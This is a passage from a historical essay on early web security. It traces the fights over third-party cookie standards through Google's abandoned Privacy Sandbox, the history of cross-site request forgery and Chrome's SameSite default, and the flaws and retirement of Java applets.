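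The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the browser returns the cookie only to ads.example, which set it. The advertiser's record of the visitor grows with every site that shows its advertisements. The advertiser doesn't know the visitor's name at first, but if the visitor orders a mower and the garden shop passes on the name and address, the advertiser can attach them to the record, including the back pain.

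Third-party cookies also have less controversial uses. Advertisers can use them to limit how often one person sees the same advertisement, and they can help a site include another company's video player or login button.

### The warning of February 1996

Web developers began discussing a standard way to recognise returning visitors in April 1995. By December there were three proposals, and the IETF's HTTP working group asked the people behind them to agree on one. David Kristol of Bell Labs, who had proposed a simpler system than Netscape's, led a subgroup that grew to eight people, including Montulli. The subgroup at first favoured a new, simpler design. But it would have had to work alongside Netscape's cookies, which were already widely used after only 15 months, so the subgroup soon decided to tidy up Netscape's version instead.

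The subgroup inherited a problem from Netscape's design, which let related servers share a cookie and had the browser judge from their names whether they were related. A business may well want shop.biz.example and pay.biz.example to share a cookie. Two rival shops that rent space at shop1.mall.example and shop2.mall.example would not want to share one, but their names follow the same pattern. The subgroup returned to this problem for years and never found a rule that worked for both cases.

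Third-party cookies looked easier to deal with. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member of the subgroup, had worked out that a company could use them to build profiles of people across many sites. He persuaded the others that Europeans, at least, would object. (The European Union had adopted a directive in October 1995 that called for people's informed consent before anyone collected their personal data.)

Holtman worked out the danger from the design, not from users' complaints, at a time when the subgroup was barely aware that advertising networks existed. DoubleClick, which became one of the best known, was incorporated only in January 1996, and the subgroup first mentioned it in its discussions that June. A review of cookies before their release could therefore have found the problem too.

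In February 1997 the remedy became part of the first cookie standard, RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997). The standard introduced the term "unverifiable" for a request whose address the user has no chance to check beforehand, such as the automatic request for an advertisement. During such a request, the browser was not to exchange cookies with an unrelated site. Browser makers could offer settings that lifted the ban, "so long as these override options default to 'off'". Montulli, who had invented the cookie, co-authored the standard that restricted its use for tracking, but his own company did not follow the rule.

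### Why browser makers ignored the rule

The text was essentially complete by July 1996, seven months after the subgroup started, but it took another seven months to appear. During those 14 months, Internet Explorer became a serious competitor to Netscape's browser, and advertising networks became common.

Paul Grand raised an early objection in August 1996, telling the IETF's steering group that the rule would hurt web commerce. One member replied that he could not see how being unable to track people would hurt advertising services much. The group thought the draft was, if anything, too lenient.

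The advertisers protested much more loudly once the standard was published. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that switching third-party cookies off by default was practically the same as banning them, because 99% of people would never change the setting. He was probably right that few people would change it. A 2001 study of more than a billion page views found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. But the same reasoning implies that when third-party cookies are on by default, hardly anyone has chosen to accept them.

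Supporters of the rule pointed out that it did not block advertisements. A network could still show one on every page, but could no longer choose it using a record of what the person had read on other sites. Yaron Goland of Microsoft replied that small sites depended on advertising and that some might close. The working group's mailing list received 69 messages on the subject in seven days before the chairman stopped the discussion.

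Netscape and Microsoft decided the matter by leaving third-party cookies on, though Netscape added a setting that let users refuse them. Many of the businesses that bought the two companies' server software wanted targeted advertising. Kristol was hardly surprised that the companies listened to these paying customers rather than to people who got the browser free.

RFC 2109 also had a technical fault. It added new items, such as a comment and a maximum age, to the line that sets a cookie, but Netscape's original description did not specify what a browser should do with items it did not recognise. In October 1996 Holtman sent a cookie in the new format to Navigator 3 and Internet Explorer 3. Navigator treated the first unfamiliar item as the cookie and returned the cookie's name and value, as intended. Internet Explorer treated the last unfamiliar item as the cookie and returned `Max-Age=15552000`,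 the cookie's lifetime of 180 days in seconds. A shop that adopted the new format would have lost track of customers who used Internet Explorer, which then had 20% to 30% of the market.

The engineers eventually solved this by putting the new format in a separate line, `Set-Cookie2`, which old browsers would ignore. But sites would have had to send both lines for years and would have gained little from the second until many browsers understood it. Browser makers had little reason to support a line that few sites sent.

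This incompatibility helps explain why the new format failed, but not why browsers accepted third-party cookies by default. A browser maker could have refused third-party cookies while still reading every other cookie in Netscape's old format.

### From RFC 2965 to RFC 6265

By August 1997 the discussion kept returning to the same arguments. One proposed compromise was the certified cookie, which would carry a digitally signed statement of how the company would use the information. Independent auditors would check that the company kept its word, and users could set their browsers to accept only certain uses. Advertisers came to support this idea, which would have let them avoid a general ban.

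Kristol then took the privacy rules out of the draft so that the group could finish the technical part, which it did by February 1998. He put the rules back, expecting a fight, but nobody commented. The steering group held the document for another two years because it wanted stronger guidance on privacy. When RFC 2965 appeared in October 2000, it still required browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, but browser makers largely ignored it.

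When people asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say no. In January 2000 it came out that DoubleClick, which was merging with the marketing database company Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and intended to sell the profiles. This confirmed Holtman's warning, but by then four years had passed and the business was much larger.

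The IETF replaced the standard again in 2011. RFC 6265 described how browsers and sites actually used cookies, so it returned to something close to Netscape's original format. It warned about third-party cookies but let each browser maker decide how to handle them.

### Safari, Firefox and Google's promise

Some browser makers eventually followed the 1997 standard. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) dates full blocking of third-party cookies in Apple's Safari to 2020 and the restrictions in Mozilla's Firefox to 2021. Firefox partitions third-party cookies, keeping a separate set for each site the user visits. In the earlier example, ads.example would still receive the number 4817 on the medical site, but would have to issue a new number on the garden shop's site. The advertiser could no longer use the cookie to connect the two visits, but a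 video player could still remember its settings within one site.

In January 2020 Google announced plans to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome within two years. Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) made this conditional on finding replacements that satisfied users, publishers and advertisers. Google argued that simply blocking the cookies would take money from sites that relied on advertising and encourage fingerprinting, in which a company recognises a device from its particular combination of settings and features. Users have much less control over a fingerprint than over a cookie, which they can delete.

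Google had an obvious interest in this argument, but it was not new. In 1996 Benjamin Franz had warned the working group that if the standard made it too hard to share cookies openly, sites would turn to methods that were harder to detect.

The replacements, together called Privacy Sandbox, were meant to keep the record of a person's interests in the browser instead of on the advertiser's server, and to release only limited information from it. With a tool called Topics, for example, Chrome would infer from recent browsing that someone was interested in gardening and share that interest with advertisers without naming the sites. It would occasionally send a random topic to make tracking harder. Another tool, Protected Audience, ran auctions inside the browser for advertisements based on sites the person had visited.

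Researchers soon found weaknesses in these protections. Several studies reviewed by Grib and colleagues showed that a company could collect a person's topics over time and probably recognise that person across sites. Others showed that Protected Audience could leak information about users.

### The competition authority

Google also had to satisfy the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which opened an investigation in January 2021. In the decision that closed the case, the CMA (2025) said it had been concerned that removing third-party cookies would stop rival advertising companies from recognising people across sites, while Google kept its own means of tracking them. It also expected important parts of the advertising business to move into Chrome, where Google could favour its own services and outsiders could not check. Finally, the CMA worried that Google might give users too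 little choice over how it used their data for advertising.

In February 2022 Google made legally binding commitments to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in the design, treat competitors fairly and limit its own use of data once the cookies were gone. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* notes that the commitments ended the investigation without a ruling on whether Google had broken the law.

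Google's two years had already run out by then. In June 2023 the CMA was still planning tests of the new tools that would run until mid-2024. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Google had postponed the phase-out several times because of technical problems, and that it was ready for a full phase-out in January 2024 when the CMA ordered a pause. The CMA's timeline includes no such order, although the commitments gave the CMA a say before Google made a final decision.

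Google gave up the plan in two steps. First, on 22 July 2024, it announced that it would keep third-party cookies and show Chrome users a prompt asking whether to restrict them. Meyer (2024), in *Google's cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite*, blamed resistance from regulators and advertisers. But the regulators did not all want the same thing. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, reported that the privacy regulator was unhappy that Google was keeping the cookies.

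On 22 April 2025 Google dropped the prompt too. Chavez (2025), in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, explained that publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers still disagreed about changes to third-party cookies. For ordinary browsing, Chrome kept the arrangement Netscape had chosen in the 1990s, allowing third-party cookies by default and letting users turn them off in the settings. Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode, already blocked them by default.

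Google then asked the CMA to release it from its commitments. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed this, partly because they feared Google might change its mind again. The CMA released Google anyway on 17 October 2025, on the grounds that its concerns had depended on a plan Google had abandoned.

### The end of Privacy Sandbox

On the same day, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire most of the tools because of low adoption and other companies' feedback on their value.

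Grib and colleagues had been measuring that adoption since June. Every week their software visited the 10,000 most popular sites in Chrome and, where it could, accepted the site's cookie consent request. The table shows how many of the sites where it gave consent used some of the main tools.

| Tool | Purpose | June 2025 | January 2026 | Google's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Audience | Choose advertisements from earlier visits by an auction in the browser | About 8% | Almost none | Retire |
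| Shared Storage | Keep data across sites while restricting who can read it | About 20% | Almost none | Retire |
| Topics | Tell advertisers a person's broad interests | Somewhat higher than in January | Nearly a fifth | Retire |
| CHIPS | Let a company mark its own cookies for partitioning | About half | About half | Keep |

Use of Protected Audience had collapsed by early August, more than two months before Google announced that it would retire the tool. The figures for sites also overstate how popular the tools were with advertising companies. Grib and colleagues saw more than 7,000 domains belonging to outside companies in their data, but only 50 of these domains used any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 in the last. For a while, a single Google domain accounted for most Shared Storage use.

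The low adoption is unsurprising because a company that switched to the new tools had to rebuild working systems and accept less information about each person, while third-party cookies still worked in Chrome. CHIPS was the exception because it took little effort to adopt and companies could use it alongside ordinary cookies.

In the cookie comparison, outside companies set ordinary third-party cookies on about 70% of sites in Chrome and partitioned ones on about 40%. In Firefox, almost all third-party cookies were partitioned. DoubleClick, which Google now owns, used ordinary cookies on about 55% of sites and partitioned ones on only about 12%.

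After refusing consent, the software still found long-lived third-party cookies on more than 40% of sites. Some may have served harmless purposes, and Grib and colleagues did not judge whether the others were legal.

They continued the weekly visits until 13 July 2026 and found no significant change. Their software used the same version of Chrome throughout, so the later figures show which tools sites still tried to use, even if newer versions of Chrome no longer offered them. The study, due to appear at a security conference in November 2026, concluded that ordinary third-party cookies were still by far the most popular way for outside companies to track users in Chrome.

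### Two explanations for their survival

One explanation is that third-party cookies, though known to be harmful, survived because companies made money from them. This fits the 1990s well, because the browser makers had been warned and had a remedy, but sided with their paying customers. It fits Google's conduct less well, because Google earns a great deal from advertising but still proposed to remove the cookies, and the CMA feared that removing them would strengthen Google's position.

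The other explanation is that the cookies are useful and that removing them would have favoured the largest firms. James Rosewell of Movement for an Open Web, the group whose complaint prompted the case, called the outcome "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. The CMA's summary of industry tests supports part of this view. Sites would have earned materially less from advertising if they had replaced third-party cookies with the new tools.

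But harm to Google's competitors does not show that people had agreed to let them track their browsing. Google had to do different things to protect competition and to protect privacy, and nobody found a replacement for third-party cookies that did both well enough for companies to adopt it.

The competition argument was also much weaker in 1997. A different default would have forced DoubleClick, then about a year old, to find another way of choosing advertisements, and no company had Google's present position in both browsers and advertising. By 2022 the CMA regarded third-party cookies as a "fundamental building block" of the services that competed with Google. Companies had built those services during the 25 years that browser makers put off the change, so the same remedy had become far more disruptive.

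It is harder to say how much privacy the 1997 default would have protected. Advertisers might have turned to fingerprinting sooner, as Franz predicted, or to the few large sites that could profile their own visitors without third-party cookies. The CMA noted in 2025 that companies could still use network addresses to track, to some extent, people who had turned off third-party cookies.

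## Cross-site request forgery and the change of cookie defaults

Advertisers can track people across websites because a browser sends a site's cookies with every request to that site, even when another site's page caused the request. The same behaviour allows cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser act on another site. Programmers described the flaw publicly in 2000, and for about 20 years developers had to protect each site individually. In 2020, Google changed how Chrome treats cookies by default.

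### How a page can use a visitor's login

Suppose a customer logs in to bank.example, which uses a cookie to recognise them from then on. When the customer fills in a form to transfer money, the browser sends the bank the amount, the recipient and the cookie.

The customer then opens prizes.example without logging out of the bank. That page contains a completed form addressed to the bank and a script that submits it. The browser attaches the bank's cookie because the request is going to the bank. The bank's server receives a properly completed form with a logged-in customer's cookie and makes the transfer.

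The same-origin policy stops the prize page from reading the bank's reply, but the attack works without the reply, and without the attacker ever learning what the cookie contains. According to an explanation reproduced in Schneier's *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, sites typically check only that a request came from an authorised user's browser, not that the user meant to send it.

*Cookies*, a draft of a future standard (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), traces the flaw to what it calls ambient authority. The address of a request determines what the server will do, while the cookie shows that the user has permission. A stranger can supply the address, and the browser then adds the cookie automatically. The draft suggests that sites could put a secret in the address instead, so that nobody could make the request without knowing the secret, but says this is "not a panacea".

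### The first warnings

*Cross Site Reference Forgery* (Burns, 2005) reports that attackers were using some form of the flaw before 2000. In May 2000, Jim Fulton gave the earliest public description that Sverre Huseby (2004) knew of. Fulton worked on Zope, a system for building and running websites, and called the problem a "client side trojan". Zope's *ClientSideTrojan* gives the example of an administrator who logs in to a server's control page and later follows a link in an email. The linked page redirects the browser to an address that deletes the company's main web server.

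LWN, a news site for Linux users, wrote in 2000 that the problem was "buried pretty deeply in the structure of the web". It suggested that users log out promptly and that servers end idle sessions sooner or check which page a request came from. It also suggested changing HTTP so that browsers marked requests the user had not made directly. LWN thought that none of these remedies was perfect or could be in place immediately.

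Peter W (2001) gave the flaw its usual name in June 2001 in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, a message to the Bugtraq mailing list. People there had been discussing the danger of letting message-board users post images, since a browser will request whatever address an image gives. Peter W replied that the real problem was the site that received the request, not the image, and that many sites were "terrible at verifying origins and intent". Within an hour, Chris Lambert (2001) answered that the problem had been "floating all around us for ages".

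The 1997 rule against third-party cookies was meant to protect privacy, but it would also have blocked forgeries that used images. Netscape and Microsoft ignored the rule, which left their users exposed to these forgeries.

### A secret token in every form

The usual defence is a token, an unpredictable value that the bank puts in its own transfer form. The bank's server refuses any transfer request without the correct token. The prize page can send a form to the bank, but the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the bank's page to find the token.

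Tokens work well, but programmers had to add them to every form that changed something, much as they had to escape text wherever a site repeated it. Even Zope's developers were slow. In April 2002 Bleutgen (2002), in *[RFClet]: What about the request method and the client side trojan?* found nothing new on Zope's page about the flaw since the previous October. Bleutgen proposed that potentially destructive functions refuse GET requests, the kind a browser makes when it follows a link or fetches an image. HTTP's rules already discouraged using GET for such actions. The proposal would have stopped the redirect in Zope's example, but a malicious page could still submit a form using POST, another kind of request.

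Many other developers had not heard of the flaw. In December 2004, *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Shiflett, 2004) explained to readers of a programming magazine how to protect their applications. The next month, *Session Riding* (Shiflett, 2005) quoted a paper's complaint that security specialists had neglected the problem and that it was missing from the OWASP Top Ten. This list of the most serious risks in web applications, published by the non-profit group OWASP, guides many programmers and testers.

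Zeller and Felten (2008) found serious examples of cross-site request forgery on four major sites, including what they believed was the first published attack of this kind involving a financial institution. They noted that people called the flaw a "sleeping giant" because so many sites had failed to guard against it. By 2010 it was well known, and Open Source For You (2010) reported that it had held fifth place on OWASP's list for three years.

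OWASP dropped cross-site request forgery from its 2017 list, explaining that many frameworks, the ready-made software programmers build sites on, now included defences and that only 5% of the applications in its data had the flaw. This was three years before Chrome's new default, so framework makers deserve most of the credit for that improvement. They had moved the work from millions of site owners to a much smaller group of programmers, but older sites and sites built without a framework did not benefit.

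### The SameSite attribute

SameSite is a label that a site can add to a cookie to tell the browser whether to send the cookie with requests that start on other sites. Chrome has supported it since 2016. The table shows when the browser attaches the bank's cookie under each of the label's three settings. The last row shows how Chrome has treated cookies without a label since 2020.

| Setting | Request from the bank's own page | Customer follows a link from another site | Another site's page submits a form by POST | Another site's page loads an image or frame from the bank |
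|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lax | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No label, in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Only if the cookie is at most two minutes old | No |

Strict gives the most protection but can confuse people. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the revision of RFC 6265, gives the example of someone who reads a webmail message and clicks a link in it to a work project. Because the link starts on another site, the browser withholds the project site's Strict cookie, and the site shows an error page even though the person is already logged in. The revision suggests using two cookies, one that allows reading and a Strict one that allows changes.

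Lax avoids this by sending the cookie when someone follows a link. Lax would still stop the forged transfer, because the prize page submits a form by POST. But if the bank's server also accepted transfers by GET, the prize page could send the customer to an address that triggered a transfer, and the browser would attach the cookie.

A "site" in this sense is also broader than an origin. Pages on help.bank.example and accounts.bank.example count as the same site, so an attacker who can inject a script into the help page can bypass the protection. For reasons like this, Bingler and colleagues call Lax a reasonable extra layer of defence and still strongly encourage developers to use tokens.

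Until 2020, a site got this protection only if its programmers knew about SameSite and added the label. So, as with Content Security Policy, the site owners who most needed help were the least likely to get it.

### Chrome's rollout in 2020

Under Google's change, sites would have to opt out of protection instead of opting in. Chrome would treat an unlabelled cookie as Lax, with the two-minute exception. A site that needed to receive a cookie in requests from other sites would have to label it None and mark it Secure, which restricts it to encrypted connections. A small shop with nobody to maintain its code would gain protection without doing anything, provided it did not rely on receiving cookies in those requests.

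Some sites relied on cross-site cookies. Comment boxes and social media buttons often need their cookies when they appear on other companies' pages, as do some systems that let people use one login for several sites. Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, a record kept by the open-source project behind Chrome, told developers to test these cases in particular and warned that some sites would have to move to encrypted connections before they could use the None setting for cookies.

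Adding the SameSite=None label could cause problems in older browsers, and Chromium kept a list of programs that were incompatible with it. Some versions of Safari, for instance, treated None as Strict, so a site that added the label for Chrome users could lock out some Safari users. Site owners with users on both browsers had to send different cookies to each.

Chrome made the two-minute exception for logins. A shop may send a customer to a separate login service, which then returns the customer to the shop with a POST request. The shop expects to receive a cookie that it set moments earlier, and the login fails without it. Chrome therefore sends a cookie with no SameSite attribute with such a request if the cookie is no more than two minutes old. An attacker can exploit the exception during the two minutes after a site sets its cookie. In 2019 Chromium called the exception temporary and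 said it would remove it some time after the release of Chrome 80.

Google first switched the new behaviour on in October 2019, for half the users of Chrome's two earliest test channels. It postponed the beta trial by one version after feedback from users and business customers. Chrome 80 came out on 4 February 2020 with enforcement still off. Google turned enforcement on for a limited group in the week of 17 February and enlarged the group twice in early March, while watching for problems and contacting individual sites.

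Google halted the rollout of Chrome's SameSite cookie changes on 3 April 2020. Schuh (2020), a director of Chrome engineering, wrote in *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* that most of the web was ready but that Google did not want to disrupt banks, online grocers, government services or healthcare during the pandemic. Schuh did not say how many sites were unprepared, but Google evidently thought that some essential ones might be, even after six months of testing. According to Redmondmag's *SameSite Cookie Changes Rolled Back Until Summer* (2020), the rollback also applied to Microsoft's Edge and to Opera, which share Chromium's code.

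Google resumed enforcement on 14 July, as Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) had announced in May, and extended it to all users of Chrome 80 and later on 11 August. Companies that managed their employees' browsers could keep the old behaviour for all or selected sites until at least July 2021. Apps that display web pages through Android's built-in component kept the old behaviour until their makers updated them for Android 12.

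The new default arrived about 20 years after Fulton's description. The number of attacks it has prevented is hard to estimate, because a successful forgery looks like an ordinary request in a server's records. The flaw is still common in new software and ranked third in MITRE's 2025 list of software weaknesses, although none of the recorded examples appeared in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Both can be true because a program that omits tokens counts as flawed even if most of its users have a browser that would block the forgery.

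### Firefox, Safari and the standard

As of 2024, neither Firefox nor Safari treated unlabelled cookies as Lax in its ordinary releases. Both had restricted third-party cookies in other ways, which prevents forgeries that use an image or a frame. But a form that takes the visitor to the bank's site makes the bank the first party, so those restrictions don't stop the browser from attaching an unlabelled cookie. A site owner whose customers use several browsers therefore still needs tokens.

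The written standard followed Chrome by several years. Bingler and colleagues' revision treats unlabelled cookies as Lax and lets browser makers apply the two-minute exception, which it still calls a "temporary, transitional measure". The IETF's steering group approved the revision on 2 December 2025. IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025) records broad agreement and no particular controversy, in contrast to the disputes over the 1997 standard. In July 2026, the HTTP Working Group's minutes still described the document as in final review.

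The group is already preparing the revision's successor, the draft by van Kesteren of Apple and Hofmann of Google. In a reply to Hewitt (2025), Mark Nottingham, who guided the revision through approval, described the successor as essentially a reorganisation of the same material. The draft keeps unlabelled cookies in a category separate from Lax, so browser makers can treat the two differently. They may therefore agree on the text without all matching Chrome's behaviour.

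### Why Google could change this default

Site owners had a strong reason to adapt, since ignoring the change could mean losing customers who used Chrome, the most popular browser. Google also had far more control over its software than Netscape had in 1995. It could switch the behaviour on for a fraction of users, see what broke and switch it off again without asking anyone to download a new version.

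Owners whose sites broke under the SameSite change could also usually restore the old behaviour by changing how they set a few cookies. Correcting `==` in JavaScript would have forced them to find and rewrite every affected comparison. The SameSite fix still took work, especially for sites that served old browsers, but only sites that needed cross-site cookies had to make it.

The change also posed little threat to advertising revenue, whereas such a threat had been the main obstacle in 1997. Only users could have lifted the 1997 ban, but in 2020 the site that set a cookie could lift the restriction itself by labelling the cookie None. Advertising networks had a strong incentive to do so, and their cookies then worked in Chrome as before. Bingler and colleagues acknowledge that SameSite does nothing about the general privacy problems of cookies, because the server, rather than the user, chooses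 the setting.

Advertisers and other outside companies used this exemption widely. Chrome now accepts a third-party cookie only if it has the None label, and Grib and colleagues still found such cookies on most leading sites. Google completed this change, but not its plan to remove third-party cookies altogether, partly because the change left the most profitable use of the old behaviour intact.

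## Java applets, a design with security in mind from the start

Navigator 2.0 could run programs in two new languages, JavaScript and Java. Netscape conceived JavaScript as a simple companion to Java. Java's designers at Sun had assumed from the start that some programs would be hostile. If haste was the main cause of the early web's security flaws, Java should have had a much better record than JavaScript.

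Netscape announced on 23 May 1995 that it would license Java, the same month Eich wrote his JavaScript prototype. According to Wirfs-Brock and Eich, the plan was for programmers to write complex interactive applications in Java and to use JavaScript mainly for pages with forms.

### How an applet ran

An applet was a small Java program inside a web page. Suppose a travel site wanted a map that visitors could drag and enlarge, which early HTML could not provide. The site's programmer would write the map in Java, and a compiler would translate it into bytecode, instructions that work on any kind of computer. The visitor's browser would download the bytecode with the page and run it.

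Sun's *HotJava(tm)*, an account of security in the company's own browser, called running downloaded code "an open invitation to security problems". Java therefore had several layers of protection:

1. The language left out the features of C++ that let a program reach into any part of the computer's memory. Sun's engineers had first hoped to make C++ safe by adding to it, but found that they also had to restrict it.
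2. An attacker could write harmful bytecode without using Sun's compiler, so a verifier checked all downloaded bytecode before it ran. The verifier worked out whether each value was a number or a reference to something in memory, and rejected code that confused the two. Otherwise an applet could have made up a number and used it as a memory location.
3. A class loader kept downloaded code separate from Java's own. If the map applet contained a component with the same name as Java's file reader, Java was supposed to go on using the original.
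4. When an applet tried to open a file or contact another computer, Java's library asked a component called the Security Manager whether to allow it.

Together these layers formed a sandbox. In Navigator, an applet was not supposed to read or write files, and it could connect only to the server it came from.

Some security specialists thought this was the right approach. In November 1995, Shostack argued that Java, despite its imperfections, was much better than most alternatives, and a month later urged Netscape to use only languages designed with security in mind. Shostack put Safe-Tcl in the same class as Java. A security-minded version of Perl did not qualify, because it was designed to handle unsafe input, not unsafe programs.

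### The Princeton study

In *Java Security* (1996), Dean, Felten and Wallach of Princeton University examined an early version of HotJava, Navigator 2.0 and Sun's Java development kit. Sun gave them the source code, so they did not have to reconstruct it as Goldberg and Wagner had with Netscape's encryption.

Some of Java's flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. To enforce the rule that an applet could contact only the server it came from, the browser looked up the network addresses of that server and of the computer the applet wanted to reach. It allowed the connection if the two lists had any address in common. But an attacker could control the directory that supplied the second list and add a false match to it. An applet running inside a company's network could then contact machines that the company's firewall was meant to protect.

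Other flaws let applets send information to outsiders or interfere with one another. An applet could also slow down or freeze the browser by using up memory and processing time. Sun considered such attacks a low priority, and they were hard to prevent because some legitimate applets needed a lot of both.

The most serious flaws were in the protections themselves:

| Protection | What it was for | What Dean and colleagues found |
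|---|---|---|
| Language rules | Keep programs within safe limits | The verifier accepted some bytecode that broke the language's rules |
| Verifier | Reject unsafe bytecode before it ran | Nobody could prove it correct, because Java's type system had no formal description |
| Class loader | Stop an applet from replacing Java's own code | An applet could create its own class loader and substitute other code |
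| Security Manager | Control access to files and the network | Programmers had to remember to call it, and an applet with its own class loader could change its settings |

Sun had said there was "no way" for downloaded code to pose as Java's own. Dean and colleagues tested this claim and found it false. Just before their paper's deadline, they also discovered that an applet with its own class loader could defeat Java's type checks, but they had no time to work out everything an attacker could do with this flaw.

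Sun and Netscape had both patched the faulty address check by then, but an applet with its own class loader could bypass the patch. Dean and colleagues concluded that Java "in its current form cannot easily be made secure". They thought the language, the bytecode format and the runtime system needed significant redesign.

Dean and colleagues traced many of the problems to how Sun and Netscape had worked. Neither HotJava nor Navigator had a formal statement of what applets should be allowed to do, so nobody could check either browser against one. The code that had to be correct for the sandbox to work was large and scattered. The researchers wrote that an analysis of which parts needed to be trusted would have revealed the problems they exploited. They also cited an example from Anderson's report for the Air Force, an attempt to build a secure version of Fortran that failed completely because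 its makers had overlooked the consequences of a single instruction.

*Java Security* (1997), a follow-up from the same researchers' institution, also covered Internet Explorer and again found a significant number of flaws. But Dean and colleagues suspected that competing systems would have fared about as badly under equal scrutiny.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

Their forecast that flaws would keep appearing was correct. Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, so its programmers could reasonably add a permission check wherever one was needed. *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, explains that the library then grew quickly until it contained hundreds of checks and dozens of permissions. Some permissions interacted in surprising ways, and a series of individually safe operations could be unsafe as a whole.

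Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 publicly available programs that attacked Java for *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*. They got 61 distinct ones to work and found that these relied heavily on nine recurring weaknesses. Oracle, which had taken over Java from Sun, and other suppliers were eager to fix flaws, but their patches often left the underlying problem in place, so attackers could replace a patched flaw with a similar one. Viega and McGraw had made the same complaint about patches in 2001.

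Criminals exploited these weaknesses on a large scale. Kaspersky's *Oracle Java surpasses Adobe Reader as the most frequently exploited software* reported that Java's share of attacks on software flaws rose from 25% in 2011 to 50% in 2012. Kaspersky's *Java under attack* counted more than 14.1 million attacks on users of the company's security products from September 2012 to August 2013, a third more than in the previous year. Reported flaws in Java rose from 51 to 161 over the same period, though most posed little danger.

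Kaspersky sells protection against such attacks, and its figures cover only its own customers. Kaspersky says in its report that Java's creators did not build it with security in mind, but Sun's account contradicts this. The company's other explanation, that criminals found it worthwhile to search for flaws in Java because it was on so many computers, is more convincing.

In January 2013, attackers were using a flaw that let an applet give itself permission to run any program on the visitor's computer. Researchers reported it on a Thursday, and by Saturday Apple and Mozilla had moved to block Java in browsers, according to Engadget's *US-CERT warns users to disable Java in web browsers* (2013). Oracle released a fix by the following Monday. But CERT/CC, the warning service at Carnegie Mellon, noted that a security company had found the fix incomplete. CERT/CC advised people to turn Java off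 in their browsers even after updating, unless they absolutely needed it. The US government's alert, CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, gave similar advice because more flaws were likely to be found.

Oracle also changed a default setting so that Java always asked before running an applet without a digital signature. This was safer than running it at once, but Dean and colleagues had warned in 1996 that people who faced repeated security questions might stop reading them and click "Okay".

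Many users had not installed the patches. About six weeks after Oracle released a new version in June 2013, only 42.5% of the Java users in Kaspersky's data had it. Updating could also leave older, vulnerable copies of Java on the computer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Oracle had promised users that updates would make Java "safe and secure" without telling them about this risk. The FTC (2015) announced a settlement that required Oracle to give people an easy way to uninstall the old copies. By then Java was on more than 850 million personal computers.

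### How browser makers removed applets

Java ran in browsers as a plug-in, a separate program that the browser started when a page needed it. Plug-ins used an interface that Netscape had designed in the 1990s. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) called that interface a leading cause of crashes and security incidents and announced that Chrome would phase it out.

Few people still needed Java in a browser, so most could switch it off or lose it without noticing. *NPAPI plug-ins in Windows 8 Metro mode* (Pizano, 2012) reported that 12% of Chrome users had run Java during a 28-day period, compared with 99.9% for Flash, a plug-in for video and animation. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) reported that the monthly figure for Java then fell to 8.9% in September 2013 and 3.7% in October 2014.

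Programmers had once built many interactive applications as applets. But Microsoft developed a way for JavaScript to exchange data with a server without reloading the page. Google used it for Gmail and Google Maps, which showed that a complex application could work without Java. Plug-ins also did not work on most phones and tablets, so sites that wanted to reach those users had another reason to replace their applets.

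Chrome 42 blocked the Java plug-in by default in April 2015, as The Register's *Chrome version 42 will pour your Java coffee down the drain* (2015) reported. Google let companies and advanced users turn plug-ins back on until September, so they had time to replace applets they depended on. The main part of this retirement took two years from Google's announcement and came 19 years after the Princeton study.

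Removing applets from Java itself took longer. In 2017 OpenJDK deprecated the applet interface, advising programmers to stop using it. Oracle dropped the browser plug-in from its new versions of Java in 2018. OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) proposed deleting the interface, arguing that current browsers and recent versions of Java could not run applets. The Security Manager, which the sandbox needed, stopped working in the version released in 2025. Oracle's *The Arrival of Java 26* (2026) announced the first version without the applet interface on 17 March 2026.

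One developer, Anthony Goubard, objected to the plan to remove the applet interface in July 2025. He described, on a mailing list run by OpenJDK (2025), tools that run applets inside programming software and had been downloaded more than 50,000 times since 2021. The leader of the removal, signing as phil (2025), answered that users had had eight years' notice and could stay on older versions. Oracle's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025) confirms that updates to Java 8 still support applets for the few companies with old browsers. It also describes rewriting thousands of Java's own tests, which had relied on the interface.

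### Haste, design and popularity

Applets are evidence that haste was not the only cause of the web's security problems. Sun had worked on Java for several years and had planned for hostile programs, yet researchers found serious flaws in every layer of its protection. A sandbox failure was often worse than the cookie and scripting flaws described earlier, which mostly exposed a person's data or account on a website. Most of the serious Java flaws could give an attacker control of the computer.

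But Java was also released quickly, without much time for care. Sun first gave it to outsiders in the spring of 1995, and it was in the production version of Navigator less than a year later. During testing, Sun changed one of the language's access rules to close a security hole. Haste may well explain the faulty address check, but it is a weaker explanation for the problems in the bytecode format, which was part of Java's basic design.

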